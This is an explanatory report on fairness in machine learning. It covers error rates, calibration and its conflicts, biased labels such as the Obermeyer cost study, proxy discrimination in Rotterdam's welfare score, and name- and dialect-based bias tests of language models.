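# Fairness on unseen data: why accurate AI models fail vulnerable groups, and how to test for it

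## What accuracy, fairness and unseen data mean

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether models that classify or score people work worse, or lead to harsher decisions, for some groups than for others. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and hospitals use them to identify patients who need closer attention. Researchers in educational testing developed several of the field's central ideas in the 1960s and 1970s. Many computer scientists returned to these ideas after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants. A model can do well in its developers' tests and still fail one group badly, partly because of how they built and tested it.

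### Training and testing

Developers start with past cases, each of which has some inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that turns inputs into a score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give least squares as a simple example. The algorithm picks the scoring rule r that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all training cases, where x stands for a person's inputs and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The best threshold is a 50% chance of the outcome if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, and higher if false alarms are worse.

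Every training case adds one term to that sum. When 90% of the cases come from one group, 90% of the terms do too, so the rule chosen in training can be one that fits this group well but everyone else poorly.

Developers usually train language models on general text rather than for such tasks, and a user later describes an applicant in words and asks for a rating. The result is still a score or a decision about a person, and the user still has to test the model on cases with known outcomes.

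Good performance on the training cases proves little, because the algorithm has already adapted to them. Developers therefore split their data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose between versions of it, and a previously unused test set to measure the chosen version. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve the word "test" for data with no role in development. If a team changes the model after seeing the test result and then tests it again on the same data, the test set is helping to choose between versions, and the result tends to overstate the model's performance.

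Even an untouched test set supports a claim about future cases only if we assume that they come from the same distribution as past ones. A distribution here is a fixed table that describes a population. Each row gives a combination of inputs and outcome and how common it is, and each new case is drawn independently from the table. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this as a fundamental assumption that practitioners often treat as a minor detail. If it holds, every pattern in the training data will reappear at the same strength in future cases.

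Under this assumption, a standard result in probability called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy, however the model works internally. With 1,000 test cases, the two will be within about 4.3 percentage points of each other at least 95 times in 100. For a group that supplies only 100 of those cases, the margin is 13.6 points. The guarantee covers only the population that the test cases came from. As *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out, mathematics cannot ensure that the model will be used on that same population; that depends on how somebody collected the data.

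Whether data are unseen also depends on what counts as a new case. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If a developer splits the segments at random between training and test sets, the same people appear in both, and the test measures how well the model does on people whose recordings it was trained on. For a claim about new patients, the sample size is 30. To support a claim about new hospitals, the developer has to keep all data from some hospitals out of training.

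In this report, "development data" therefore means all the data that developers use to train, tune and first test a model, including the held-out test set. Unseen data are cases from people, places, times or conditions that the development data did not include. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, which can take several forms.

### Accuracy as an average

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right, averaged over everyone in the test set. It is therefore also a weighted average of the accuracy in each group, and the weights are the groups' sizes. Suppose that 90% of people belong to a group for which the model is right 98% of the time, and 10% to a group for which it is right 68% of the time:

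0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 68% = 88.2% + 6.8% = 95%

A buyer who sees only the 95% accuracy figure cannot tell that the model is wrong about nearly one in three members of the smaller group, sixteen times its error rate for the larger group. If the same model is used in a town where the two groups are equal in size, its accuracy falls to 83%, even though its error rate for each group stays the same.

The weights also affect which version of a model a team chooses. Suppose a new version raises accuracy in the large group from 98% to 99% but lowers it in the small group from 68% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises to 95.1%, so a team that ranks versions by overall accuracy will adopt the new one.

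Averaging hides errors on rare outcomes as well as on small groups. Suppose a model is tested on 18 cases and only one is positive, meaning the outcome is present. If the model answered "negative" every time, it would be 94.4% accurate (17 out of 18) but miss the only positive case.

### Two kinds of error

Sorting cases by what the model predicted and what then happened helps show what accuracy leaves out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 loan applicants would default, and the lender refuses anyone the model flags as high risk.

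| | Model flags | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (200) | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Would repay (800) | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives |

Accuracy is (160 + 760) / 1,000, or 92%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model misses, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on the size of the other class. A model that flagged nobody would still be 80% accurate, but its false negative rate would be 100%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who would default, here 160 of 200, or 80%.

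When a model predicts loan default, a false negative loses the lender money, while a false positive denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. "Positive" means only that the predicted outcome occurs, whether that outcome is bad, like default, or good, like success in a job. In a model that predicts job success, the false negative is the error that denies someone a chance. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and anyone who reads a fairness report should first check which outcome counts as positive.

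### Three definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to essentially three. Suppose the table above describes group A, and the same model scores 1,000 applicants from group B, of whom 100 would default. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, is 20% in A and 10% in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
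|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Defaulters flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Repayers flagged | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of group flagged | 20% | 12.5% |
| Default rate among the flagged | 80% | 64% |
| Default rate among the rest | 5% | 2.3% |

In the formulas below, P(X | Z) means the share of people with X among those with Z.

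Demographic parity holds when the model selects the same share of every group:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

The model in the table fails demographic parity. Its fairness gap, the difference between two groups on a chosen rate, is 7.5 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer could satisfy it by hiring well-qualified people from one group and picking at random from the other. Something close to this can happen by accident when a model has little training data on the second group. Second, where base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, since a model that flagged all the defaulters and nobody else would flag 20% of A and 10% of B.

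Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. It compares like with like, defaulters with defaulters and repayers with repayers:

P(flagged | outcome = y, A) = P(flagged | outcome = y, B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula requires equal false negative rates when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. The model in the table passes. A perfect predictor always passes, while a model that predicts well only for the majority fails. Critics reply that when base rates differ, the most accurate model possible with the available inputs will usually have unequal error rates, so equalizing them makes predictions worse for somebody. Barocas and colleagues answer that the comparison at least shows who is harmed by the model's mistakes and gives its owner a reason to collect better data on that group. They concede that the comparison is of little use if the label itself reflects past injustice.

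Calibration by group concerns what a score means. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should have the outcome, in each group separately:

P(outcome | score = s, A) = P(outcome | score = s, B) = s, for every score s

A judge or loan officer can interpret a calibrated score without knowing which group the person belongs to. Calibration is also the easiest of the three criteria to meet. Barocas and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, without trying to make it fair, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Training tends to produce this result when the inputs reveal group membership. A vendor who offers calibration as proof of fairness may therefore be describing a result of ordinary training.

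### Why equalized odds and calibration conflict

The model in the table satisfies equalized odds. Suppose it assigns an 80% risk of default to the people it flags and a 5% risk to the rest. Both scores are correct in group A. In group B, only 64% of the people with a score of 80% would default, so the score overstates their risk. For the 80% score to be correct in group B while the model still catches 80 defaulters, it can flag only 20 repayers there instead of 45. The false positive rate in B then drops to 20 of 900, or 2.2%, against 5% in A, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds. Applicants who would repay are now more than twice as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

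Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the constraint into one equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups share the same PPV and the same FNR but differ in p, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model whose flags are never wrong (PPV = 1) and one that misses every positive case (FNR = 1).

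ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk by COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova settled part of the dispute by examining 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and finding both claims correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With that difference, an imperfect score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

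Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average over the group equals the base rate p. Let u be the average score of those who have the outcome and v the average of those who do not. Then p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, so p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × v. If u and v are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both groups only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can almost meet all the conditions only if the base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. Their result applies equally to human decision-makers.

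Both criteria must apply to the same output. If the model gave group B the correct scores of 64% and 2.3%, its scores would be calibrated, and a lender who refused everyone above 50% would still have equal error rates in both groups. But defaulters' average scores would still differ, at 65% in group A and about 52% in group B. An owner who reports that a system is "calibrated and has equal error rates" may therefore be correctly describing calibrated scores and equal error rates in the lender's decisions.

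All these quantities describe one population at one time. According to the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), traditional methods for making models fair typically assume that the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as the development data. A fairness result measured on a test set therefore depends on this assumption, just as an accuracy result does.

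### Discrimination without intent

EU law on racial and ethnic discrimination, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), is based on treatment and disadvantage rather than error rates. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin, as when a lender subtracts points for ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. A lender that subtracts points for certain postcodes may be discriminating indirectly, even if it doesn't intend to. National rules may let claimants use statistics to establish indirect discrimination. Outside criminal cases, once claimants show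 facts that suggest discrimination, the other side generally has to disprove it.

A model can fall under the second heading without anyone intending harm. Its algorithm may have minimised an average error in which a small group had little weight, or its inputs may have unintentionally carried information about group membership. Chouldechova gives a simple measure of the resulting harm. If a high-risk rating brings a longer penalty than a low-risk one, people who will not reoffend serve longer on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. The extra time equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With penalties of 24 and 12 months and a gap of 20 percentage points, that is 2.4 months.

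Such figures alone cannot settle a legal case. Barocas and colleagues stress that a gap caused by a spiteful decision-maker can look the same in the statistics as one caused by an inequality that existed before any decision. Whether the rule was necessary is a separate question, which depends on what else the owner could have done.

US law calls the corresponding idea disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the consumer-law organisation NCLC. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it from lending supervision in April 2026, ending a standard that had been in its credit regulation since 1977 (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The Education Department followed in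 July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). One of the country's oldest civil rights groups is now challenging the lending rule in court (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). For now, an American lender whose model has a large unintended gap faces less risk from federal regulators than a European lender faces from claimants.

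### Which groups are vulnerable

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. In this report, "vulnerable" describes people who are few in the data, poorly recorded in it, or least able to contest a wrong decision. Protected and vulnerable groups only partly overlap. Women are a protected group but make up half of many datasets, while residents of remote villages have no special protection in most laws and may hardly appear in a hospital's records. Combining attributes quickly shrinks the numbers, so a dataset with many women and many disabled people may include only a handful of disabled women over seventy.

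Inaccurate records are harder to notice than small sample sizes because they affect the test data as well as the training data. If doctors have often missed a disease in some group, the records list the patients they missed as healthy. A model that also misses these patients will be counted as correct, so its measured false negative rate for the group will be lower than the true rate.

People's ability to contest decisions affects what a model's owner can learn after launch. An applicant with a lawyer, or with time and fluent English, may get a wrong refusal reversed, and the correction enters the records. Someone who never finds out that a model was involved doesn't complain, so the wrong refusal stays in the data as an ordinary case.

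## Checking what the model is trained to predict

Accuracy, error rates and calibration all compare a model's predictions with the label. If the label measures something other than what the decision is about, a model can do well on all of them and still harm a group, so anyone judging a model should check the label first. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues wrote in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that algorithms "aimed at the wrong target" were by far the more common problem in their work, as quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021).

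### A worked example

Suppose a hospital offers extra help to patients whose predicted cost is 8,000 or more, and its model predicts everyone's cost without error. Spending per unit of medical need is 1,000 in group A but 700 in group B, where people get less care when they are ill.

need at the threshold = 8,000 / spending per unit of need

Group A: 8,000 / 1,000 = 8 units

Group B: 8,000 / 700 = 11.4 units

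The hospital turns away a patient from group B with 11 units of need, whose care costs 7,700, and accepts a patient from group A with 8 units. If the outcome is "costs 8,000 or more", both error rates are zero in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds. Suppose each group has 100 patients with at least 8 units of need, and 60 of those in group B have fewer than 11.4 units. If the same model's decisions are instead measured against the outcome "needs 8 units or more", the false negative rate is 0% in group A and 60% in group B.

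### The Obermeyer study

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* (Becker's Hospital Review) named the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, along with the health records of the people it scored, whereas outside researchers rarely see more than a commercial algorithm's outputs.

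The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

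The team tested calibration by group, comparing Black and white patients with the same score. They ran the test once with next year's cost as the outcome and once with measures of health.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

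Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, and they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the lower spending, such as transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

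To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say this rise would have happened if a closer measure of need had replaced cost. That overstates what a new label could do, because the swap relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, which no model can know in advance. A second experiment is a better guide. The team trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of scores.

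| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a large increase but still much smaller than the simulated one. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect. Black patients made up 19.2% of actual enrollees, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores.

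### Changes since 2019

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the model on a new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped the manufacturer would build on this in a later version of the product.

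Some other scores have been moving in the same direction, or have at least been checked for similar problems. Milliman (2020), which sells a competing product, examined its own models for signs of racial bias, including two for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. *MDPCP Pre AH Risk Score Specifications and Codebook Version 2* (The Hilltop Institute, 2020) describes a score that Maryland's state primary care programme gives doctors for the risk of an avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit. This is close to the avoidable-cost label in the table above. There seems to be no published count of vendors that still predict total cost.

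Since January 2025, certified health-record software in the United States has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including its intended use, the data it learned from and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A federal rule of October 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), drops this requirement, so buyers will soon lose one way of finding out what a tool predicts. Most of the rule takes effect around the end of December. The US health department has also stopped using disparate impact to identify racial discrimination by organisations it funds, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. A hospital that wants to know what a score predicts should now require the vendor to disclose this in their contract.

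### Labels that record human decisions

Hospital bills at least record spending correctly, but other labels record a judgment, such as a recruiter's decision to hire, a supervisor's rating or a police officer's decision to make an arrest. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns to predict what recruiters did. If they turned down good candidates from one group, those candidates enter the data as negative cases, and the model gains accuracy by turning down others like them. If an employer tests a language model against past hiring decisions, a high score means only that the model agrees with the recruiters.

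Arrests are a common label in criminal justice. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) explains that a model that treats arrests as a reliable sign of crime learns to repeat the bias in them. If police watch one group more closely, more of its offences end in arrest, and its members look more dangerous than equally law-abiding people in other groups. The reoffending rates in the COMPAS dispute also count only recorded offences, so some of the gap between black and white defendants may reflect policing, though the records alone cannot show how much.

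### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees only the performance of people it hired. Researchers call this "selective labels", and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists it among the known problems with decision-support models. Suppose that loan officers used to interview applicants from group B, refused those who seemed unreliable, and kept no notes. If the interviews worked, the group B borrowers in the data are more reliable than other applicants with the same income and credit history. A model trained on this data will underestimate the risk of lending to group B once the interviews stop, and some people will take on debts they cannot repay. If the officers had followed a different unrecorded rule, the model might overestimate the risk. The lender cannot tell from its loan records which error the model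 is making, because they contain no outcomes for the people it refused.

Investigations cause a related problem, because people who were never investigated are often recorded as innocent. Suppose 4% of benefit claimants in each of two groups commit fraud. An agency investigates a random 20% of claimants in the first group and a random 5% in the second, and every investigation reaches the correct conclusion.

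Recorded fraud, first group: 20% × 4% = 0.8%

Recorded fraud, second group: 5% × 4% = 0.2%

A model whose inputs reveal group membership will rate the first group as four times as risky as the second, even though the two groups behave identically. If the agency then sends investigators where the scores are high, the gap will persist in next year's records.

### Why a held-out test set cannot reveal these faults

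The labels in a held-out test set usually come from the same bills, recruiters or investigators as the training labels. Training fits the model to the probability of each recorded label given the inputs, and testing counts how often the model's predictions disagree with the recorded labels, so neither step uses the outcome that the decision is about.

Testing a model against recorded cost cannot show whether cost reflects need equally well in every group. Two hospitals could have identical records even if spending reflects need equally well across groups at one, while many sick people in group B go untreated at the other. A model would get the same test results at both, overall and for each group, however large the test set. Testing on patients from a new hospital does not help either if the label there is also cost. The problem is more obvious with selective labels, because applicants the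 lender refused appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

Testing against a faulty label can also lead a team to pick a worse model. Of the three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained, the one trained to predict total cost was best at finding expensive patients but selected the fewest Black patients. A team that ranked the models by how well they predicted cost would have chosen it. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, compared ten of the most widely used scores this way in 2016. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* also concludes that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check.

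### Ways to check a label

The most informative check compares the score with a second measure of the outcome. The reviewer sorts people into bands by score and compares the groups on the second measure within each band, as in the Obermeyer study. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) applies this check to a model that used age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when compared with an outcome that also counted cases found by blood test. Including race as an input had not solved the problem, because the training labels left out undiagnosed cases.

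A second measure may have the same fault as the first. A chronic condition enters a hospital's records only after someone diagnoses it, so if Black patients saw doctors less often when ill, the true difference in the Obermeyer study may have been larger than 4.8 against 3.8. The best second measure comes from a random sample drawn regardless of earlier decisions. A benefits agency can investigate such a sample, and a lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. Both approaches cost money, and neither is acceptable where a wrong decision could put someone in danger.

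A first check doesn't need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that examines how well a model can learn each candidate label within each group. In the cost case, AEquity identified the least biased of the three labels using 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. But it can only choose among labels that someone has already collected.

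When the label is a human judgment, the owner can ask experts to re-judge a sample of cases without seeing the original decision or, where possible, the person's group. Two experts should judge each case independently. If they often disagree, the label is unreliable no matter who supplies it. Experts may also share the original decision-makers' prejudices, they often work from the same incomplete files, and they cannot tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

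A written case for the target should state what the decision is for, what the label records, why the label can stand in for that purpose in every group, and which alternatives the model's owner rejected. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* covers this in its first stage, before any question about performance. There are usually alternatives. A lender, for example, has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that such choices can widen or narrow the gap in selection rates between groups. Passi and Barocas add that an employer may find another target that serves the business at least as well and disadvantages fewer people, which is relevant to whether the original rule was legally necessary. A written case can make a poor target sound reasonable, so the reader should ask for data behind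 each claim.

When no better label is available, the choice of inputs can still reduce the harm, although the *Playbook* warns that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the Obermeyer data to train simple and complex models to predict future cost, and found that leaving out some inputs can make a score both fairer and better at finding people in need. An input that mostly predicts spending, and adds little information about illness, shifts the score towards spending and away from need.

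### Auditing the goal itself

All these checks take the purpose of the decision as given. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that does so "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors confirm that the model meets the target equally well for everyone. The public then sees the choice presented with an auditor's approval. They call this "bias laundering", but do not suggest that auditors intend it. A better label would not always help, because a model with balanced errors can still serve a punitive welfare policy.

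One reply is that an audit can cover the choice of target. In its risk framework, NIST, the US standards institute, already asks organisations to document a system's purpose and to decide whether to use AI at all, and UNESCO's impact assessment covers whether adopting it is justified. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept this and want to build on such procedures rather than create a new regulator. Auditors would ask who chose the objective, what else they considered and why the proxy represents the social goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the existing rules are patchy. Some are voluntary, and the EU's AI Act encourages the involvement of affected groups only "where appropriate". The EU has also postponed the relevant requirements for high-risk systems.

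The health-care case supports the reply up to a point. The manufacturer could fairly say that the programme existed partly to save money. But total cost was a questionable label even for that goal, because such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. A model trained on those avoidable costs selected about 50% more Black patients (21.0% of those selected, against 14.1%). An auditor could have shown this from data while accepting the hospital's goal. Data cannot settle whether scarce nursing time should go to the sickest patients or to those whose care would save the most. An auditor can make the hospital state its answer publicly, but only someone with authority over the programme can change it.

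## Finding bias when group membership is not an input

A model that never receives anyone's race or sex may still receive proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. Lenders and employers often answer questions about bias by saying that their model doesn't receive the attributes themselves.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove bias

Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one district. A rule that rejects everyone from that district rejects 80% of B and 20% of A, a gap of 60 percentage points, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

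A learning algorithm can arrive at such a rule from records of past discrimination. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and recruiters used to reject 60% of applicants from B and 20% from A, paying no attention to where anyone lived. A developer deletes the group column and trains a model to predict the recruiters' decisions from the district alone. Group B makes up 80% of the district's residents and 20% of everyone else, so the records show:

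Rejected, inside the district: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% = 52%

Rejected, elsewhere: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 20% = 28%

The district now predicts rejection, although the recruiters did not use it in their decisions. If the employer turns down everyone whose predicted chance of rejection is above 50%, it turns down everyone in the district, including the fifth of group A who live there. The gap between the groups grows from the recruiters' 40 points to 60. With the group column left in, the employer would have rejected all of B and nobody from A, so deleting the column narrowed the gap from 100 points to 60.

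Deleting the district as well may not be enough, because many weak clues together can reveal a person's group. Suppose A and B are the same size, and 60% of B and 40% of A share some trait, such as shopping at a certain chain. A person with that trait has a 60% chance of belonging to B. If someone has ten such traits, and the traits are independent within each group, the odds of belonging to B are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. Removing every input that differs between groups would often mean removing income, education and job history, which would leave little to predict with.

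### Rotterdam's welfare score

Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud and investigated those who scored highest. The journalists' organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information laws to obtain the model, its code and its training data. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website where visitors can try the model, points out that language skill, one of the inputs, can be a proxy for ethnicity.

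Other inputs included age, sex, marital status, the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sport, and how well they could persuade others, according to Global Voices' *Undertones*. The model would rate a multilingual mother in her twenties or thirties as a fraud risk whatever she had done. The city could have fixed part of this problem by removing sex, which the model used directly. Language skill is a harder case because the city could argue that people who read little Dutch make more mistakes on Dutch forms.

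Under the EU test for indirect discrimination, that defence works only if the rule is necessary. Experts cited by Lighthouse Reports argued that the score was only marginally better than random selection. If so, a random draw would have found nearly as much fraud without singling out people with poor Dutch, so it is hard to see how the score was necessary.

### Recovering the attribute

Testers can look for proxies by training a simple classifier to predict group membership from the model's inputs. They first need the group membership of a sample of people, which they usually get by asking them. If the classifier beats guessing on people it wasn't trained on, the inputs contain information about group membership. Removing inputs one at a time then shows which of them matter most.

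Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this test. If group B is 10% of the population, answering "A" for everyone is 90% accurate, while answering "B" for everyone in the district and "A" for everyone else is 80% accurate. The district then looks useless for predicting group membership, yet rejecting everyone in it still rejects 80% of B. Balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy in the two groups, avoids this problem because it is 50% for the constant answer and 80% for the district.

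Balanced accuracy also limits how differently a model with the same inputs can treat the two groups. Any model's decisions can serve as guesses about group membership, with "B" for everyone it rejects and "A" for everyone it accepts. If the gap is the rejection rate in B minus the rejection rate in A, then:

balanced accuracy = (rejection rate in B + acceptance rate in A) / 2 = (1 + gap) / 2

If no classifier could predict group membership from the inputs with more than 55% accuracy, no model using those inputs could have a gap of more than 10 points between groups. The district's 80% allows a gap of 60 points, and the rejection rule produces exactly that gap. But this limit depends on the best possible classifier, and a simple one may miss a combination of inputs that a more complex model would find. A simple classifier's failure to predict group membership is therefore only weak evidence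 that the gap is small.

Testers can run a similar check inside a language model, using its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for race and gender in models that screened CVs. They averaged the activations over texts about one group, did the same for the other, and took the difference:

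direction = (mean activations, group 1 − mean activations, group 2) / standard deviation

A new text's position along this direction indicates which group the model associates with it.

A model may encode an attribute without basing its decisions on it. A language model has to keep track of a candidate's sex to write "she" in a summary, but it may still rate men and women alike. Karvonen and Marks found that four models showed minimal bias in simple hiring tests but became biased when the prompt also gave a company's name, location and culture. Across all their experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white candidates and female over male candidates.

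To find out whether a model uses an attribute, the tester has to change the model's internal representation of it and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks moved the activations along the race and gender directions to the midpoint between the two groups. The differences in interview rates then fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, including where models had inferred race from the name of a college. So the earlier decisions must have depended on those directions, or on something closely tied to them. Buyers of commercial models can rarely run this test because they have no access to the activations.

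### Paired tests and their controls

A paired test gives a model two versions of the same case that differ only in a clue to group membership, such as the name on a CV. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the clue caused the difference. Attribute recovery shows only that information about group membership is available, not that it affects the answers. Social scientists used paired tests on human employers long before anyone tried them on language models.

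Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job advert. They gave 525 AI-written CVs the surname Williams and first names typical of Black women, white women, Black men or white men. They then changed the first names of top-ranked candidates to names from another group and counted how many dropped out of the top places. On average, 45.75% of the CVs in the top five dropped out.

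The researchers also ran controls in which they swapped names within a group, added ten typing errors, or replaced line breaks with spaces. These changes sometimes disturbed the ranking about as much as changing the group did, so part of the 45.75% reflects general instability rather than discrimination. A tester should compare the effect of changing the group with the effect of a swap within a group, and check whether one group gains more often than it loses. An unstable ranking is also unfair to applicants, since a typing error can keep someone from getting an interview, but removing information about race would not make the ranking stable.

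Paired tests can also miss bias completely, because each one covers only the clue that the tester changed. For example, the rule that rejects everyone from a district passes every test that changes only names.

### Dialect

Even after an employer deletes the name from an application, the dialect of the applicant's writing can still imply their race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 *Nature* study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when prompts mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only the use of African American English implied it. The 2026 paper suggests that safety training may suppress prejudice against groups named in the text but not prejudice against their language. Some of the prejudice may arise before safety training, because filters remove a disproportionate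 share of African American language from training data.

The models in the *Nature* study are now old, but researchers keep finding similar bias in newer ones. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji tested ten models with downloadable weights, according to Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences, and each group expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. From over half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady", Abdullah and Orji found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier tests had compared only the two American varieties, which made it hard to separate the effect of race from that of social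 prestige. Adding a standard and a non-standard variety from Nigeria helps to separate them.

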